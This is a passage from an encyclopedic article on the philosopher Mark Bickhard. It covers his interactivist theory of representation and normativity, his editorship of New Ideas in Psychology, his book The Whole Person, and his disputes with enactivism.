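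The thesis about meaning is harder to test, because a machine could give excellent answers without representing anything for itself. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues similarly that if statistical associations link a system's symbols only to one another, the system does not represent what they mean, however apt its output. This is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Bickhard would agree that links between symbols are not enough, but he would not expect adding a camera to help, because it would only add correspondences between the system's internal states and the world.

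Some philosophers also doubt that language needs grounding of this kind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) calls the demand a redundant and unfeasible "myth", arguing that words only ever connect with a world that people have already put into concepts. Bickhard's argument about levels directly challenges this, because those concepts need to get their content from somewhere. Gładziejewski's side of the dispute has also come up in work on language models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites his paper and examines whether a match between a model's inner structure and the world could give the model's states content.

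Agents are a harder case for Bickhard than language models that only produce text. Suppose an agent writes a program and tests it. It moves on only if the tests pass, and otherwise uses the error message to revise the code. When the tests fail, the agent seems to have found its own anticipation to be false by the standard of the 1998 paper. It has not done so by the 2015 standard, because it loses nothing if the program never works.

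Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, build on the later standard. They use Bickhard's account of normativity to argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness, a larger claim than the one about representation. They point out that hunger matters to the hungry body. They also maintain that computation is only a description an observer applies to a physical system. That is hard to reconcile with the robot, whose bumper goes in whether or not anyone describes the robot as computing.

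Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar objection from Kanai, whose slogan is that a map needs a mapmaker but a mechanism does not. They reply that two systems could have the same causal organization while only one had anything at stake. Their reply depends almost entirely on the importance of having something at stake. A critic who accepts the argument against encodings can still ask why a system must be able to perish before it can be wrong.

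## Journal editor and theorist of persons, from 2005

Bickhard's fullest answer to that question is in *The Whole Person* (2025), a book he was already preparing in 2015. By then he had edited *New Ideas in Psychology* for ten years. The journal publishes theory in a field where most journals publish mainly empirical research.

The French library catalogue Sudoc lists Pierre Moessinger, John Broughton and Richard Kitchener as the founding editors of *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1983. Kitchener also co-edited a 1996 collection that included Bickhard's chapter "Troubles with Computationalism". Bickhard took over the journal on 1 January 2005, with his longtime co-author Robert Campbell as co-editor, and the two opened their first volume with a four-page editorial.

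The journal's field is "theoretical psychology in its broadest sense", according to RePub's *New Ideas in Psychology*, and it also takes ideas from other disciplines. Paco Calvo, Aarre Laakso and Toni Gomila guest-edited a special issue on dynamics, and their *Call for papers* (2006) welcomed experiments only if they bore explicitly on a theoretical debate. In 2011 Bickhard and the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke introduced a special issue on cognitive robotics, and in 2012 he and the psychologist Jack Martin introduced one on "The New Psychology of Personhood". All three subjects were close to Bickhard's own work.

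Besides editorials and short introductions, Bickhard's list of publications has seven articles in the journal from 2005 to 2017, one of which is a manifesto for interactivism. Readers may ask who reviewed an editor's own papers. The post did not give him a new outlet, though, because he had already published six articles there between 1994 and 2004, about the same rate.

Bickhard's vita of December 2016 still lists him as the journal's editor. Bennett Schwartz, who studies memory at Florida International University, published an *Editorial statement* in the journal in 2018, and his university profile lists him as its current editor. Schwartz therefore probably succeeded Bickhard in 2017 or 2018.

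### Work with Jack Martin and Jedediah Allen

Psychologists usually study memory, perception or personality separately and leave the question of what a person is to philosophers. Martin, who taught at Simon Fraser University in Canada, wanted psychologists to take up the question too. A year after the special issue, he and Bickhard edited *The Psychology of Personhood* (2013), which approaches the question through philosophy, history, social development and narrative. PhilPeople lists chapters by Kurt Danziger, on the history of the categories people use for persons, and by the philosopher Charles Guignon, on personhood as something a human being achieves. Bickhard's chapter, "The Emergent Ontology of Persons", is an early version of an argument he makes at length in *The Whole Person*.

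With Jedediah Allen, Bickhard returned to the dispute over whether knowledge is innate or learned. They published nine papers and commentaries together between 2011 and 2018. The "pendulum" in the title of their 2013 paper refers to the field's swings between the two answers. Allen and Bickhard object that both sides assume children start with a fixed stock of representations, supplied by the genes or the senses, and assemble everything else from it.

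Bickhard makes a related point against Noam Chomsky in *Inter- and En- activism* (2016). Chomsky argued that a child could not work out a language's grammar without some limits on which grammars to consider, and that the child's surroundings do not supply enough of these limits, so the rest must be innate. Bickhard replies that this does not follow, because limits may also come from the nature of language itself, which he thinks rules out many grammars. He also collects passages in which Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of innate concepts, doubts his own conclusion. "I am inclined to think that the argument has to be wrong," Fodor said in a volume published in 1980. Fodor kept the position because he saw no serious alternative, but Bickhard thinks he has one himself.

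### A world of processes

*The Whole Person* has twelve chapters and nearly 500 pages. In the preface, Bickhard says the system grew as he extended his early model into neighboring fields, and that he did not set out to build one. He calls the result skeletal and presumes it contains undiscovered errors.

The book's thesis is that persons are a natural part of the world. Bickhard regards them as the "one remaining holdout" against scientific explanation, which he blames on a mistaken picture of nature. Anyone who thinks the world consists of particles pushing one another around will have trouble accounting for truth or responsibility. In Lehigh University's *From Substances to Processes*, he reviews how philosophers have responded to this problem. Descartes posited two kinds of substance, Hobbes posited only atoms, and the idealists posited only mind.

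Bickhard wants to replace substances with processes, and he argues that scientists have been doing this for centuries. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and now explain it as combustion. Heat, once thought to be a fluid called caloric, turned out to be random motion, and life, once attributed to a vital fluid, turned out to be a self-reproducing process. His examples are selective, since doctors also made progress by finding microbes, and geneticists by finding a molecule. Bickhard could answer that microbes and molecules are organized processes too, but his case would then rest more on physics than on history.

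Bickhard gives the argument from physics in the 2016 paper. Point particles have no size, so if the world contained nothing else, they would never meet and nothing would happen. Particles could affect one another through fields, such as gravity, but what a field does depends on its organization. He says that in current physics there are no particles, only excitations of quantum fields that come in whole units. The vibrations of a guitar string also come in whole units, but that doesn't mean the string contains particles of sound.

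He needs this argument to defend emergence. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim held that a new arrangement of particles may produce new regularities, but that the basic particles have all the causal power. Bickhard replies that Kim assumes what he needs to prove, because treating only particles as possible causes rules out organization from the start. If the world consists of processes, Bickhard argues, organization cannot be left out, because every process is organized and its effects depend on that organization.

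This removes an obstacle to emergence, but Kim's worry still applies to a physics of fields. Someone can accept that a brain is a pattern in quantum fields and still suspect that the fields do all the causing and the mind adds nothing. Bickhard can reply that the mind is one of the patterns and is therefore a cause. Whether it is a new *kind* of cause depends on whether it has properties that simpler processes lack. The property that matters most to him is normativity.

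### Candle flames, bacteria and frogs

Most distinctions in physics have no good or bad side. A positive charge, for instance, is no better than a negative one. Bickhard thinks normativity can be grounded in a thermodynamic difference between two ways a process can last.

An atom lasts because it is in an energy well, which means it keeps its organization until something hits it hard enough to break it up. It would last even if nothing ever touched it. A candle flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state an isolated system settles into, and it exists only as long as something keeps it away from that state, so it goes out under a sealed jar.

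A candle flame helps keep itself burning, since its heat vaporizes more wax and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls this self-maintenance. On his account, whatever helps such a process continue serves a function for it, as drawing in oxygen does for the flame.

For a bacterium that switches between swimming and tumbling, swimming serves a function when it leads toward sugar and does harm when it leads away. To switch at the right time, the bacterium must be able to swim, tumble, detect which way it is heading, and switch according to what it detects. Bickhard calls its self-maintenance recursive because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

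This differs from the more common view, which Ruth Millikan defends, that a part gets its function from its history. On that view, a heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier hearts get passed on. Bickhard accepts that this explains why hearts exist, but he thinks a heart's function depends on what it contributes now. His view has the advantage that a function can make a difference to the animal, which its ancestry cannot do directly. The disadvantage is that it implies functions in some odd cases. A forest fire dries out the trees ahead of it, and on Bickhard's account the drying serves a function for the fire.

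Representation arises when a creature has to choose. The bacterium's surroundings trigger its swimming or tumbling, but a frog with a fly and a worm in reach needs an indication of each possibility before it can select one. Such indications serve a function because trying something impossible is a waste. Bickhard's example is a person in the middle of a forest who wants to open the fridge for a beer.

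Lundh describes the resulting theory as having three parts: the representation, its content, and the actual situation. The representation is the frog's anticipation of eating. Its content is the set of conditions that must hold for the anticipation to come true, and in the actual situation those conditions may or may not hold. The content needs no inner reader because it belongs to the anticipation itself. The frog could not anticipate eating without presupposing something edible.

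Bickhard thinks that only something that can perish can be wrong, apparently because no outcome is better than any other for a system with nothing to maintain. But this explains why error matters to a frog better than it explains what error is. Suppose a frog flicks at a pebble, and the lunge happens to carry it out of a snake's reach. The indication that it could eat was false, although acting on it saved the frog's life. Truth therefore depends on whether the anticipated outcome would occur, not on whether it helps the frog survive, and a robot's anticipations can fail in that sense too. Bickhard can insist that the robot's failure is an error only for its owner, but the thermodynamics alone does not settle that.

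### From agents to persons

Bickhard describes the evolution of the human mind in four steps: knowing the world by interacting with it, learning, emotions, and reflective consciousness. The longest chapter of *The Whole Person*, at more than 180 pages, is about what happens when creatures with all four live together.

People, unlike rocks, behave differently depending on what others think of them. When Ann meets Ben, what she can do depends partly on how he understands the situation. His understanding includes her, along with her understanding of him, and so on without end. Neither of them can work this out, so they need a shared understanding, which is the situation convention of Bickhard's first book. In *The Whole Person* he treats such conventions as a new level of reality, because they exist between people rather than in any one of them.

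On Bickhard's account, persons emerge at this level, and language is central to the process. A human infant is already a biological agent and becomes a person by growing into a social world. A newborn therefore seems not to be a person yet in his sense, although this would not settle how anyone ought to treat one. He then turns to rationality, psychopathology and ethics, each of which involves its own way of going right or wrong.

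The book also defends responsibility. Philosophers often picture an action as a chain of causes and then ask whether the agent started it. Bickhard thinks this question has no good answer, since an agent who had to decide to act would also have to decide to decide. He prefers to see a decision as self-organizing, the outcome of a person's values and considerations interacting. Someone who does wrong after weighing the alternatives is responsible because the act depended on those values, even if earlier events produced them. Many philosophers have defended free will along similar lines, and the usual objection is that nobody chooses the processes that made them who they are. Bickhard answers that those origins do not change what the person can do now.

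### Whether the book leaves out feeling

Lundh admires *The Whole Person* and finds much of it persuasive, though he thinks it repeats itself and needed more editing. Martin and Campbell praise it without reservation on the publisher's page, but both had worked with Bickhard for years.

Lundh's main complaint is that a book about the whole person contains little about sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or the taste of food. Bickhard describes experiencing as a flow of anticipating what could happen next. He says the qualities of experience, which philosophers call qualia, become explicit only when someone reflects on that flow. Lundh takes this to imply that only animals capable of reflection have feelings. That would be unusually strict, since many researchers suspect that every animal that can learn is sentient.

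Bickhard does not seem to think that emotions require reflection. In the 2016 paper, he counts pain, pleasure and emotions as primary experience, which does not require reflection, and he says that some animals have emotions without being able to reflect. The book's evolutionary sequence also places emotions before reflective consciousness. Its table of contents lists two separate treatments of emotion, although Lundh found both brief.

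The passages that worried Lundh criticize something else, the "hard problem" of consciousness. David Chalmers gave this name to the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Bickhard thinks philosophers make the problem impossible to solve by treating the qualities they find when they reflect on an experience as ingredients of that experience.

Lundh still has a point, because a frog in pain presumably feels something even though it cannot reflect. Bickhard says that before reflection, the quality of an experience is present only as a potential that reflection can realize. So he can say what pain does for the frog, but he says much less about why it hurts. Lundh also objects that the book does not discuss how it feels to be a body, which he considers basic to a person's sense of self. The omission is surprising, since Bickhard practiced psychotherapy for some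 fifteen years.

### Interactivism and enactivism

Bickhard's theory is closest to enactivism, the view that cognition is something living things do by acting. Enactivism grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as one that continually produces its own components, a process they called autopoiesis.

Bickhard says that both programs began around 1970 with the insight that life and cognition belong together, and he quotes his own dissertation, which calls knowing "an intrinsic characteristic of any living system". So the theory was concerned with organisms from the start, even if the thermodynamics came later. He dates the idea that anticipations can be true or false to his 1980 book on language, and the move beyond abstract machines, which cannot capture timing, to his 1983 book with Richie. The account of normative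 emergence followed in 1993.

Bickhard's main criticism of enactivism is that it focuses too much on what happens inside a system. Autopoiesis is about a system producing itself, and later enactivists still define autonomy by how a system's internal processes support one another. He thinks autonomy depends on how well a system uses its surroundings to keep going, and that it comes in degrees. He also doubts that every living thing is a unit. A field of crabgrass spreads by runners, some alive and some decaying, and there may be no fact about how many plants it contains.

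The two sides also disagree about representation. Many enactivists reject inner representations altogether, and Bickhard agrees with their objections to encodings. But he points out that people making sense of a situation together, as enactivists describe, rely on what they have learned, which may be wrong. He counts anything that can be wrong in this way as a representation.

He says, more harshly, that enactivists only label living things with words like "precarious" and never explain how anything can matter to an organism. He quotes Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, who wrote in 2005 that autopoietic systems exist far from equilibrium, but objects that the definition of autopoiesis leaves this out. An enactivist could reply that Bickhard also has to explain how a fact about thermodynamics supports a claim about what is good for a bacterium.

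### Recognition and present position

The American Psychological Association made Bickhard a fellow three times, through its divisions for theoretical and philosophical psychology (2014), developmental psychology (2015) and general psychology (2016). He also served on the board of the Jean Piaget Society from 2005 to 2016.

Bickhard turned 80 in 2025. Lundh's review of that year, the latest dated account of his post, describes him as a professor in Lehigh's philosophy department. He also has an appointment in psychology at Lehigh, which still uses his full Luce title. His home page lists him as director of the Institute for Interactivist Studies.

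The journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* began taking submissions in August 2023 for a special issue called "Interactivism in Perspective". According to the British Society for Phenomenology's call for papers, the confirmed contributors included Allen and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, and Bickhard was to respond to every accepted paper.
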